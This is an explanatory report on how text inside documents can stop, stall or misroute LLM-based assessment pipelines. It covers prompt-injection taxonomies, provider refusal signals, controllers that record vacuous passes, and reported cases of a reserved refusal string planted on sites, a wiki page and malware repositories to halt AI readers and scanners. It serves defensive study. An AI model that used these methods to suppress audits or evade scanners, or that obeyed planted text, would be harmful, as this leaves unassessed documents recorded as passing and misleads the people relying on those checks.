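# How Document Content Can Stop or Silence AI Assessment Systems, and What Prevents It

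## How AI document assessment works and who might want to stop it

AI document assessment is the use of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, to judge documents that people would otherwise read. Organisations apply it to résumés, court filings, software packages and compliance papers. The software around the model, called an assessment pipeline, takes in a document, has the model judge it, and acts on the result or records it. The pipeline is vulnerable because someone outside the organisation usually wrote the document. Some text makes the model decline the task, stall or return output that the next program cannot use. The remaining checks may then never run, and the record may not show that they were skipped. Some people include such text deliberately, while others write it without knowing that a machine will read their work.

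### From upload to record

Suppose a company asks each of its suppliers for a paper on how it protects customer data. At intake, each supplier uploads a PDF to a portal, which logs the sender and the time and may reject files above a certain size. A second program then extracts the text stored in the file, which can differ from what a person sees on the page. The extracted text may include comments, footers and white lettering on a white background. Hidden text in résumés, the subject of Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, relies on this difference.

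Most of the problems start at the next step, prompt assembly. The pipeline builds the model's input, called the prompt, by joining the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the question about the document, and the extracted text. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many commercial services that accept uploads also merge these parts into one prompt, often without clearly separating them or tracking who supplied each one.

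The pipeline sends the prompt to the model, usually on a provider's servers. Some providers run a safety classifier, a separate model that checks the input or the output and cuts off content in forbidden categories. So the call may return a full judgement, a partial judgement or a refusal, along with a field called the stop reason, which only roughly indicates why the output ended.

In the simplest pipelines, the model's one answer is the whole assessment. In others, more steps follow. The model might label the supplier's paper "handles payment data", and the pipeline then uses that label for routing, which means choosing the checklist, specialist model or member of staff that gets the document next. Tool calls follow, in which one program might look up the supplier's certificate number in a public register while another compares the encryption clause with the company's own policy. Evidence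 capture stores the passages, tool results and logs that support the judgement, so that an auditor can reconstruct it a year later. The final record holds a pass, a fail or, if the designers provided for it, a status such as "assessment incomplete".

The order matters because every later step may depend on the first model call. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes pipelines in which the model's output selects the tools and their sequence. If the call ends early, the model makes no routing decision, so no tool runs and there is no evidence to store. Olejnik's example is a design document or source code with a trigger string in a comment, a footer or a pasted log. Olejnik reasons from how such pipelines work and names no organisation that lost an assessment this way. The argument does show that a stop does the most damage at the router, where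 it prevents every later check, while a failure during the closing summary loses only the summary.

### Why the document can act on the model

A language model has no separate inlet for orders. Before the prompt reaches it, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a number. If the instructions come to 400 tokens and the supplier's paper to 6,000, the model receives a single row of 6,400 numbers and computes from the whole row a probability for every possible next token. In symbols, it estimates

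p(x₆₄₀₁ | x₁, x₂, …, x₆₄₀₀)

and nothing in that expression makes x₁ to x₄₀₀ more binding than the rest. The software picks a token, adds it to the row and repeats the computation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the same account in a passage that ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes: inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

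Developers use special tokens to separate the operator's text, the user's text and the output of tools, and they train the model to weigh each differently. But these markers are part of the same token sequence as the text they label, and only training gives them any effect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how well this works using probes, which are measurements of a model's internal state that indicate which speaker it attributes a passage to. Injected text that imitated a trusted role was represented in the same internal region as that role, whatever its label. When an attack inserted fabricated reasoning into user prompts and tool outputs, models treated it as their own. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, where the baselines were near zero, and the degree of confusion predicted success before the model had produced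 any tokens.

If that carries over to assessment, it is a problem, because many of the documents being assessed are full of sentences that sound like an operator's. Policies tell reviewers what to do, and court orders give commands. Someone writing such a document can produce a passage that reads like an instruction to the AI without trying to deceive it or having any reason to interfere.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction although the operator meant it as data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides it by who supplies the text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and enters the text as part of a query. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in something the model takes in on another person's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the attacker doesn't have to interact with the system.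 Document assessment mostly belongs to the indirect kind. Application portals are harder to classify because the applicant uploads the file, but the recruiter asks the question and receives the answer.

NIST likens the mixing of data and instructions to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The NCSC objects to the comparison because database programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed values separately. With language models, according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, every remedy of this sort tries to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. The agency prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with some authority that an outsider can manipulate it into using. In an assessment pipeline,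 that authority is the power to pass a document, fail it or send it elsewhere.

Some text can stop a model without instructing it to. Olejnik describes reserved strings that trigger Anthropic's Claude models to end a response with a refusal. A safety classifier may also cut off a document because of its subject matter. Either can stop even a model that never follows instructions in documents, so protection against prompt injection covers only part of the problem.

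### A good verdict or none

Most public discussion of planted text concerns people who want a favorable assessment. In *LLM01*, an older entry from the risk lists of the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an applicant uploads a résumé containing an injection, and the employer's model recommends the candidate regardless of the résumé's contents. The Record reports a near-identical example from the NCSC, in which hidden text in a CV instructs the software to approve it for interview. Security engineers would call both examples integrity attacks. NIST defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker.

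An availability attack tries to prevent a system from giving a usable answer. NIST defines it as interference that disrupts the ability of "other users or processes" to get timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. The definition's inclusion of processes matters because, in a pipeline, another program generally receives the model's answer first. Lian and colleagues built one-line attacks for uploaded Word files. Their "task suppression" text, an availability attack, instructs the model to ignore the request and return a fixed refusal that looks like a file error. Their "framing manipulation" text, a different kind of attack, instructs it to describe the document in slanted terms.

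Getting a favourable verdict is harder than stopping the assessment, because the model has to deliver the verdict in the format the pipeline expects. The false judgement also stays on file, where a person can compare it with the document and the tool results. A stopped call leaves no judgement to contradict, but its effect depends on how the pipeline handles an unfinished check. A pipeline that fails closed holds the document, which leads to a delay or a human review. A pipeline that fails open lets the document through, just as it would after a favourable verdict. An attack on the model's availability then compromises the integrity of the whole assessment, even though the model never produces a false statement.

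Three effects recur in this subject:

- **Denial of service** makes an assessment unavailable by stopping it, delaying it or exhausting its budget. A bidder attaches an enormous annex to a tender, the model works through it for hours, and the deadline for objections passes.
- **Audit suppression** prevents a check, or the evidence of it, from entering the record. A supplier's paper ends the model call before the certificate lookup, and the file shows no failed lookup because none took place.
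- **Misrouting** sends a document to the wrong check, tool, model or person. A contested court filing carries text that leads the model to label it a routine notice, and it goes to a lighter review.

Misrouting is easy to overlook because every component appears to work. It can also happen even when the model gives no overall verdict. Akdemir and Levy (2025), who work at the job site Indeed, illustrate an attack that targets the categorical fields a pipeline extracts from a document. If later steps sort candidates by those fields, one altered value determines who sees the résumé.

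### Who might do it

Security engineers describe a threat by its actor, goal, knowledge and access. NIST classifies attackers by knowledge, from white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, including its internal parameters, to black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about it. The most important form of access here is what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify material the model will take in.

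| Actor | Goal | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person or firm under assessment | A pass by default, a delay, or a human reader in place of the model | Usually slight: public documentation, guesses, the outcome of earlier attempts | Writes the whole document |
| A third party | To stall someone else's application, or to keep a reviewer from noticing something | Often slight; may not know which assessor will read the text | Can insert text into material that the author quotes, attaches or builds on |
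| A tenant of a shared system | To slow other customers' assessments or run up the operator's bill | Better: uses the same service and can experiment on it | Own uploads, plus whatever queue, quota or index the tenants share |
| An innocent author | None | None | Writes the whole document |

The first row makes assessment unusual. An attacker usually has to find a way to get text in front of a model, such as planting it on a web page or sending an email that an assistant will open. In an assessment, the assessor asks for the text and can't proceed without it, and the party with the most to gain or lose from the outcome writes it. A supplier who may resubmit after a rejection can also make up for knowing little at the start by learning from each result. The main restraint is that the supplier's name is on the document.

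A third party lacks even that restraint. In the threat model of Lian and colleagues, an adversary prepares a file and a user uploads it without knowing that it contains anything odd. The adversary doesn't need an account with the service or access to its instructions. In assessment, the adversary's text could arrive in an email that a litigant attaches as an exhibit, or in a contribution that a software maintainer accepts from a stranger. The victim may then be the person whose name is on the document, such as an applicant whose application stalls and who is blamed for a passage someone else wrote.

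In a shared system, one user's documents can disrupt the assessment of another's. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports a warning that customers of a multi-tenant service, where several organisations use the same installation, may be able to infer things about each other's documents even with authentication controls in place. That warning concerns information leaks, but shared queues and spending limits also create an availability problem, because one tenant's uploads can use up the capacity or budget that others need. Similarly, one document can disrupt the rest of its batch, and Olejnik advises operators to isolate each document's state so that a single refusal cannot stop the whole batch from being processed.

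Some authors stop an assessment by accident. For example, a supplier may include a security test report at the company's request, and the report may quote attack code that triggers a safety classifier, which cuts off the assessment. Penalties for planted text don't prevent this, because the supplier planted nothing. An operator also can't tell from a stopped call alone whether it came from a cheat, a saboteur or a conscientious supplier.

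### Where the standard lists put these attacks

NIST's classification is the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. The current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, dates from March 2025. It gives indirect prompt injection the code NISTAML.015 and sorts its effects by what the attacker damages. Integrity attacks are NISTAML.027. Availability attacks are NISTAML.016, and under them NIST lists these techniques:

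- Time-consuming background tasks, with a code of their own (NISTAML.017): a short injected text sets the model to lengthy work before it answers the request.
- Inhibiting capabilities: the text tells the model that it may not use certain functions, such as search. In an assessment pipeline this could switch off the certificate lookup and leave everything else running.
- Disruptive output formatting: the model's answer comes back empty, or with altered characters that break the next program's call.

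All of these techniques are relevant to document assessment, but the evidence for them is thin. NIST describes them as proofs of concept and cites the same single earlier work for each. NIST's scheme also fits parts of this subject badly. It classifies attacks, so it doesn't cover the innocent author, and its indirect availability techniques all rely on an injected prompt, which leaves out the reserved string and the tripped classifier. Audit suppression falls under two headings, because the missing check is a loss of availability but NIST puts attacks that suppress or hide information sources under integrity.

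The other common reference is OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The current edition, OWASP (2026), was published in August 2026 and renumbers several risks, so codes in older procurement papers may now point to the wrong entry. Prompt injection remains first, as LLM01:2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines it as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor altering the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This definition is broader than the one above and can include authors who meant no harm.

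Delay and exhaustion fall under unbounded consumption, which has moved from tenth place to sixth and is now LLM06:2026. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* already covered oversized inputs and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up the victim's costs. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the new edition shifts the emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no expense, especially with models that reason at length before they answer. A third entry, improper output handling (LLM10:2026), concerns software that does too little to validate what a model returns. A pipeline that files an empty answer as a completed check arguably has that flaw.

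The rankings are weak evidence of how often any of this happens. For 2026, OWASP combined a practitioner vote, which carried three-quarters of the weight, with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on the incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams defending hard against injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the incident counts cannot confirm it, since a rare problem and a well-defended one would both produce few entries. Stopped assessments can also go unreported because someone has to notice an incident before reporting it, and a check that never ran gives an operator little to notice.

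## What a model reports when it stops, and how the record goes wrong

An operator can first notice a stopped assessment in the reply from the provider's server. Pipelines reach most commercial models through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another, and providers publish manuals describing the replies. A manual is good evidence that a failure path exists. If Anthropic documents a reply with a success code and no judgement, a pipeline built on its models can receive one. The manuals do not show how often deployed pipelines receive such replies or how many pipelines misclassify them.

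### Three kinds of refusal

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal for Claude models. They reach the pipeline in different forms, so a program written to catch one can easily miss the others.

A classifier refusal occurs when a safety classifier ends the call, either before the model has written anything or partway through its answer. The reply carries the stop reason `refusal`. In an example from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the server counts 412 input tokens and no output tokens, the content is an empty list, and a separate field gives the policy category as "cyber". The other named categories cover biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and the rest of the usage policy. The category can also be blank. For every named category except the one on reasoning, Anthropic acknowledges that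 harmless work can trigger a refusal. One of the reserved strings that Olejnik describes also produces a classifier refusal.

When the classifier stops a response partway through, the pipeline receives only a partial answer, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. A program that keeps it may record three problems when the model would have listed seven.

The operator's own prompt can trigger the reasoning category. Anthropic's examples include a request for a "reasoning" or "trace" field in the model's output, which a designer might add so that an auditor could later follow the judgement. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or for the evidence behind the result.

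An input validation error comes earlier, when the server finds something in the request that it does not accept and returns HTTP status 400. HTTP is the protocol that carries web traffic, and every reply starts with a three-digit code. Codes in the 200s mean success, the 400s a fault in the request, and the 500s a fault in the server. Most programming libraries turn a 400 into an exception, which halts the program unless the code handles it, so this kind of refusal is hard to overlook.

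The last kind is a refusal that the model writes itself, in ordinary prose. The API returns it just as it would return a judgement, with no field marking it as a refusal. The fake file error in Lian and colleagues' "task suppression" attack is a refusal of this kind. To detect one, a pipeline has to inspect the answer, for example by requiring a set format and rejecting anything else.

### Why a refusal counts as a success

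Anthropic sends a classifier refusal with status 200, the ordinary code for success. The code describes how the server handled the request, and the server did receive a valid request, apply the provider's rules and return a well-formed reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that errors mean the server could not process a request, while the stop reason shows why a completed reply ended. The same page describes successful responses as containing valid content, which is misleading for a refusal, whose content may be empty.

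Streaming is also a practical reason for the 200 status code. Many applications receive the answer piece by piece as the model writes it. The server sends the status code before the first piece, so a classifier that fires partway through is too late to change it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also uses 200 when the classifier fires before any output. Google, by contrast, sends an error event inside the stream.

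Operators with many documents often submit them as a batch, a set of requests that the provider processes on its own schedule. As with the status code, Anthropic labels a refused item in a batch "succeeded" because the request ran and produced a reply. A batch of 1,000 supplier papers could therefore come back with every item marked "succeeded", and those labels would not show how many papers the model had assessed. The same can happen in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, which are programs in which a model chooses its own next steps. As Anthropic described the toolkit in early 2026, a run can end with a result of type `success` whose stop reason is `refusal`.

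Anthropic warns developers that monitoring based on error rates never detects refusals. The monthly bill is also a poor way to find them. When a model refuses before producing any output, Anthropic charges nothing in some categories and charges as it would for any other request in the rest, so no unusual charge appears.

A document that triggers a refusal can also cause refusals later in the conversation. To give the model the earlier turns of a conversation, an application normally resends them with each new request. If turn five contains the text that triggered the classifier, the requests for later turns contain it too. Anthropic therefore tells developers to remove or rephrase that turn, or to clear the history, and states that refusals will otherwise continue. Automatic retries, the usual remedy for network faults, don't help much because the same model usually refuses the same request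 again. Each attempt also counts against the customer's rate limits.

### The equivalent signals at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google signal these events differently, and each uses more than one method. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's guide to structured output, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, Google's *Safety settings* for its Interactions API, Google's *Safety and content filters* for its cloud platform, and Microsoft's description of the OpenAI models it hosts. "Probably not" marks replies that the provider treats as ordinary responses but whose status code it does not specify.

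| Provider and event | What the pipeline receives | Would a monitor of HTTP errors register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: classifier refusal | Stop reason `refusal`, sometimes with empty content | No; the status is 200 |
| Anthropic: input validation error | Status 400 | Yes |
| OpenAI: the model declines | An explanation in a separate `refusal` field | Probably not |
| OpenAI: a content filter interrupts | Finish reason `content_filter`, perhaps with partial output | Probably not |
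| OpenAI: a monitor stops an agent | Status 403 and a policy code | Yes, if the block comes before streaming begins |
| Google, Interactions API: a filter blocks input or output | Status 400 and a code such as `safety` | Yes, though in a stream it arrives as an error event |
| Google, cloud platform: a filter blocks output | Finish reason such as `SAFETY`, with the text removed | Probably not |
| Microsoft, hosted OpenAI models: a filter blocks input or output | An error response that identifies the category | Yes |

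The differences matter most when an organisation changes supplier. On Google's Interactions API, a blocked document raises an error. On Google's cloud platform, the company's sample code receives a normal response object whose text is `None`. A firm that moved a pipeline from the first to the second without changing its assessment logic could lose its only warning that a document was blocked. Moving from Microsoft's hosting to OpenAI's own API carries a similar risk. Microsoft's default filters also look for prompt injection, so the planted text can itself trigger a visible error there.

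OpenAI's separate field for refusals is easier for a program to test for than a refusal written in prose. OpenAI added it because a refusal may not fit the output format that the developer specified. For its newer Responses API, OpenAI lists the reasons why a response may be incomplete: the token limit, a message limit, the content filter, and new input that interrupts the model. A refusal by the model appears instead as a type of message content, so code that checks only whether the response is incomplete may miss it. Bad input has its own code, `invalid_prompt`, which OpenAI's *Cancel a response* places in an error field inside the response object.

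On Google's cloud platform, generation can stop because the output contains sensitive personal information or recites existing material too closely. An assessor that quotes its evidence word for word could plausibly trigger either stop, for instance by copying an identity number from a résumé or a paragraph from a published standard. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default on recent Gemini models, which makes stops over subject matter less likely, but customers can't configure the filter for personal information.

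Some OpenAI safeguards can affect more than a single call. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra monitoring for models it classes as High or Critical in cyber capability. If suspicious traffic passes a threshold, requests return the error code `cyber_policy`, and OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access unless the customer has attached a separate identifier to each end user. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate defensive work. It describes a similar scheme for GPT-5 aimed at biology and chemistry, in which it may delay a streamed answer while it runs further checks. If the answer fails them, no text appears.

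A company that assesses suppliers' security reports under one shared identity could therefore lose the service for all of them because of what a few sent. That denial of service would be serious but easy to notice, because a run of errors is harder to record as passes.

### When the model chooses the checks

Olejnik argues that when a model refuses at the router, the pipeline makes no routing decision, calls no tools and captures no evidence. Olejnik adds that the record of the stop can resemble a normal completion unless the controller, the ordinary program that runs the pipeline, treats the stop as an error.

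The number of checks lost to a refusal depends on how much the controller leaves to the model. Suppose the company requires eight checks on every supplier. If the controller works through a fixed list and uses the model for only one check, a refusal loses that check and the other seven still run. If the model chooses which checks to run, a refusal at the start loses all eight. The document's text also can't influence a router that sees only the supplier's name and the document type. Operators have good reasons for letting a model choose, since many documents need only a few of the available checks and each check costs money. But doing so lets the unread document influence which checks run.

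Routing also makes the gap harder to find afterwards. A fixed list of eight checks produces eight rows in the record, so a missing result leaves an empty row that is easy to notice. A routed pipeline writes rows only for the checks the model selected, so its normal records vary in length. An auditor who finds a record with no tool results can't tell from its length alone whether the model decided that no checks were necessary or stopped before deciding.

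A routing decision can also be missing for reasons other than a refusal. Claude may reach its output limit while naming a tool, which leaves an unusable fragment. Google's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* includes a code for when the model generates an invalid tool call. Claude also has a stop reason called `pause_turn`, which means that a series of tool calls on Anthropic's servers has reached its limit, ten rounds by default. The application should then send the conversation back so that the model can continue. If the controller treats the pause as the end of the response, the assessment ends early.

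### From "no findings" to "no problems"

The record goes wrong when the controller interprets silence. Here is a simple controller in pseudocode, a sketch of a program in near-English:

```
problems = empty list
reply = ask_model(instructions, document)

while reply.stop_reason is "tool_use":
    results = run_tools(reply)
    add any failed checks in results to problems
    reply = ask_model(instructions, document, results)

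if problems is empty:
    record(document, "pass: no problems found")
else:
    record(document, "fail", problems)
```

With an ordinary document, the model requests the certificate lookup, the controller runs it, and any failure goes on the list. With a document that triggers a refusal, the first reply has the stop reason `refusal`, so the loop never runs, the list stays empty, and the program records a pass. The program contains no false statement about any check, but its last step records a pass whenever the list is empty, whether every check succeeded or none ran.

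Logicians call this vacuous truth. Let R be the set of checks that ran. The program tests whether

for every check c in R, c found no problem

and this is true when R is empty, just as it is true that every unicorn in the office has been vaccinated. A person who reads "pass" in the record takes it to cover Q, the set of checks that the company requires. That conclusion follows only if R contains everything in Q, which the program never tests. A stop after three of eight checks is in one way worse than a stop at the start, because the file then contains three genuine tool results and looks like the product of a finished assessment.

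Anthropic's own teaching examples come close to this pattern. One runs tools for as long as the stop reason is `tool_use` and returns any other reply as the final response. Another builds a long answer from several calls, and would return an empty string after a refusal without output. Neither example is about refusals, and on the same page Anthropic tells developers to check the stop reason every time. But developers copy examples, and a function that returns an empty string passes the problem on to whatever program called it. A cruder program that tried to read the first item in an empty list might be safer, because it would crash and someone would investigate.

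Checking for `refusal` would only partly fix the sketch above. Claude sometimes returns an empty reply with `end_turn`, the stop reason for a normal ending, typically after it has received tool results. According to OpenAI's guide to structured output, the model always tries to fill in the requested format, which can lead it to invent values when the input is unrelated to the task. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to return empty parameters in such cases, but in an assessment, an empty list of problems would then mean either that the paper has no problems or that the model could not assess it. OpenAI also suggests having the model return a specific sentence for unsuitable input, which avoids this ambiguity.

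One small piece of evidence suggests that software in real use has reported refusals wrongly. CodSpeed's *fix(responses): map refusal stop_reason to incomplete status in streaming* records a change merged in about April 2026 into LiteLLM, an open-source library that translates between different providers' APIs. Going by the title, the change gives streamed refusals the status "incomplete", which implies that the library previously gave them another status. A pipeline that relied on that status could have misread refusals even if everything else in it worked correctly. The record does not show that any organisation lost an assessment as a result.

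### Two hundred documents, one refusal

An example with invented numbers shows how far one refusal can spread. A company divides 200 supplier papers among ten conversations of 20, perhaps so that the model can compare each paper with the ones before it. In one conversation, the fifth paper triggers a classifier refusal. The controller records an empty result, then sends the sixth paper along with the conversation history, which still includes the fifth paper.

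The sixth paper and every later one in that conversation also get refusals, so 16 papers (5 to 20) go unassessed. The other nine conversations finish normally. If the company had made a separate call for each paper, with no shared history, only the fifth would have gone unassessed.

In both cases, a monitor of HTTP errors shows 200 requests, 200 replies with status 200, and no errors. If the controller follows the pseudocode above, the record of the shared conversation also contains 16 unearned passes, 15 of them for suppliers whose papers had nothing wrong with them. If the company holds unfinished assessments instead, those 15 suppliers wait because of someone else's document.

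A trigger at position k in a conversation of n documents prevents n − k + 1 assessments. In a conversation of 20, a trigger in the first document can prevent all 20 assessments, and one in the last can prevent only that document's own. If every position is equally likely, the average loss is 10.5 assessments. When documents are processed in the order they arrive, a supplier who uploads early can do more harm than one who uploads late.

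Sharing a conversation among documents also magnifies a low rate of accidental refusals. Suppose each document triggers a refusal with probability p, independently of the rest. With separate calls, the pipeline loses on average a fraction p of its documents. In a shared conversation, document k is assessed only if none of the first k documents triggers a refusal, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.01 and 20 documents per conversation, these probabilities add up to about 18.0, so the pipeline loses on average about two documents in every 20, or 10%. Over 200 papers, it would lose about 20, compared with two if it used separate calls.

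All of this assumes the controller leaves the triggering paper in the history. Some controllers may drop a turn that received no answer, in which case only one paper is lost, even in a shared conversation. A batch behaves like separate calls if each item contains only one paper.

### What the law requires on record

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides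 otherwise.

The duty covers only part of document assessment. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. It also includes systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law, but not purely administrative systems such as those that sort files. Systems that screen software packages or suppliers' compliance papers would not normally be high-risk.

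Article 12 was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. An organisation planning around these dates should check the consolidated text of the Act, since the timetable has already changed once.

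It is debatable how far Article 12 covers stopped assessments. A hiring system that passes or rejects people it never assessed plausibly presents a risk to their rights, which would make the refusal an event worth logging. But the Article doesn't mention stop reasons or unfinished checks. It prescribes specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include details such as the period of each use and the database searched. A provider of hiring software could log the time, status code and result for every résumé, and the log would look complete even if it recorded a refused call as a 200 and a pass.

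The model provider's records may not fill the gap. OpenAI warns customers that alerts from its misalignment monitoring are not a complete audit history, and advises them to keep the records they need. The six-month retention minimum is also short. If a rejected applicant brings a claim after a year, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the only log entry showing that the model never assessed the résumé.

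## Reported cases of planted text aimed at AI assessors

Providers' manuals establish that a document can stop an AI assessment, but not that anyone has tried to make this happen. Since 2025, security companies, bloggers and one AI agent have reported cases in which someone apparently did try. Some of their evidence is about intent, such as a passage about nuclear weapons inside a program that never uses it, which makes sense only as a message to an AI reader. Other evidence shows that a model stopped or a record was incomplete. None of the cases below includes the strongest evidence, which would be an organisation accepting a document as safe after its scanner had stopped.

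Many of the reports come from companies that sell security products, including Check Point, JFrog, SentinelOne, StepSecurity and Zscaler. Their researchers examine malicious files for a living, but the companies gain customers when a threat looks serious. Their findings that an attack failed, or works only on badly built scanners, are more persuasive than their forecasts because those findings go against the companies' own interest.

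### A test string in public documentation

Developers who build software on Claude need to test how it handles refusals. An older copy of Anthropic's page on streaming refusals, whose sample code uses Claude Opus 4.1, gives them a reserved string to send as a prompt. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string let developers trigger a classifier refusal every time and see how their program handled partial output and a missing explanation, without writing a request that broke Anthropic's rules.

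The filter reacted to the string anywhere in the model's input, including in a retrieved document or a tool's output. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) compares the string to EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design. People use EICAR to test their own scanners, but a stranger could leave Anthropic's string where someone else's software would read it. Claude also ended its response when the string appeared, whereas an antivirus program reports EICAR and goes on to the next file.

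The string drew wide attention in early 2026. Frichette credits the original research to Austin Parker. Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec in January, reported that giving Claude a link to Anthropic's documentation page and asking what it was seemed to end the conversation. Moratti expected that people could put the string in malicious programs to prevent analysis, or use it to break scrapers (programs that collect web pages in bulk), and people tried both within months.

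Site owners were among the first to plant such text. The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of the blog to try to cut down on AI-generated spam. When asked about a page containing the string, Claude's chat product paused the conversation and displayed a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the conversation. cerement posted the string on a personal site on 13 February, a couple of days after it had "made the rounds" (*of agents and refusals*, 2026).

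Testers disagreed about how reliably the trigger string worked. Olejnik calls it deterministic, and Frichette says it works reliably anywhere in the prompt. Aphyr, testing web pages through the chat product, found that Claude ignored the string in page headers and ordinary paragraphs and stopped only when the string was inside one kind of HTML element. A reader of the blog had earlier put the string on other sites, apparently to no effect.

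Frichette and Aphyr may have been testing different things. Frichette describes text that a program places directly in the prompt. A chat product first fetches and converts a page, and Aphyr noticed that it often used a stored copy instead of the current one, so the string may never have reached the model intact in some of the failed tests. Frichette also tried a second reserved string, for software that handles hidden reasoning, on several models and found that it did not reliably do what the documentation described. Olejnik, however, presents both strings as dependable.

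### A stopped agent and a disputed repository

The clearest report of an actual stoppage comes from the affected agent itself, Clawtom, which is built on Claude. It ran on a schedule and fetched its own Wikipedia talk page, among other things. Someone posted the string there with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". After that, every session that fetched the page ended without an error message. Clawtom and its operator took twelve hours to find the cause.

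A silent stop can mislead the person investigating it. In this case, the operator first saw usage policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. They removed the Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept failing, probably because the string was still in the context saved from earlier runs. They eventually cleared that context and changed the code to replace the string before the model could read it.

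This case is rare in having evidence of both intent and effect, but that evidence comes from one account. Its author presumably had to piece together the stoppages from logs and from the operator, since a session's end can't be observed from inside it. The agent was also not assessing documents, but an assessment pipeline that fetches outside material in the same way, for example to check a supplier's website, would have been open to the same attack.

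The evidence that the string has appeared in malware is less clear. Frichette lists one sighting in malicious software. The best-known case involves Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that steal developers' passwords and access keys and, in many versions, use them to publish infected software packages. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP released the worm's source code. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* reports that the refusal string was in the GitHub account of someone who had copied the code and proposed an addition to it. OX could not tell whether this person belonged to TeamPCP, and its evidence for a link is mostly that both seem to like cats.

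Two later accounts make more definite claims. Dataminr (2026) lists refusal strings among TeamPCP's deliberate techniques and places them in repositories that the attackers controlled. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a report on different malware, describes the string as part of the leaked worm itself. OX's account is the most detailed of the three, but it supports neither claim. It shows only that someone near the worm's code wanted Claude to stop reading a profile page, not that the worm itself contained a defence against AI scanners.

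Dataminr's report also shows how easily an analyst can infer intent from odd text. Its researchers found an invisible sentence in TeamPCP's announcement of a hacking contest that asks an AI to answer ethically and without sexual content. They then saw the same sentence in at least twelve kinds of position in their own AI-assisted analysis, including between tool calls, and concluded that the attacker was systematically probing AI analysis tools. But text copied from one announcement would not normally appear between an agent's tool calls. A simpler explanation is that some part of the analysis software was adding the sentence, and if so, the sentence may have had nothing to do with TeamPCP.

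By then the string had stopped working or soon would. Frichette has added a warning that, as of May 2026, Anthropic has patched the behaviour and the string no longer works. A later version of Anthropic's documentation, *Streaming refusals*, which has sample code for Claude Opus 4.7, already omits the string, as does the current page. Neither version mentions the removal, so Frichette is the only source for the date. If that date is right, the copy OX found may never have stopped anything. Olejnik's scenario of a reserved string in a footer also no longer works on Claude, although a document on a forbidden subject can still cause the same kind of stop. Olejnik considers that route less predictable because it depends on the provider's policy and the surrounding text.

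### Should a reserved stop string exist?

Site owners wanted the string because it let them turn away AI readers without having to detect them first. One reader asked Aphyr whether scattering it through code repositories would make Claude refuse to work on them. Aphyr thought it would and was inclined to do it. People who publish their work freely but object to AI companies using it have few other tools, and most of those work only if the scraper cooperates.

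The string was poorly suited to the purpose because anyone who knows a fixed string can delete it. Another of Aphyr's readers complained that publicising the trick would prompt someone to build a filter for it, and some agent developers did. A coding session published on Traces shows that Clawdbot, a personal AI assistant, removed the string from its input, and clawtom submitted a similar filter to the project it runs on. A determined scraper could therefore ignore the opt-out, but the string would still stop an assessment pipeline whose designers had never heard of it.

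The more serious objection is that a string doesn't show who placed it or whether they had any right to refuse. A blogger can reasonably object to an AI reading a diary, but a supplier who has applied for a contract can't, because the application was submitted to be read. Frichette gives the example of a customer on a shared system who plants the string in their own sessions so that an automated compliance checker can't examine them. Attackers could also use the string to detect Claude, since a system that stopped on reading it was almost certainly using that model.

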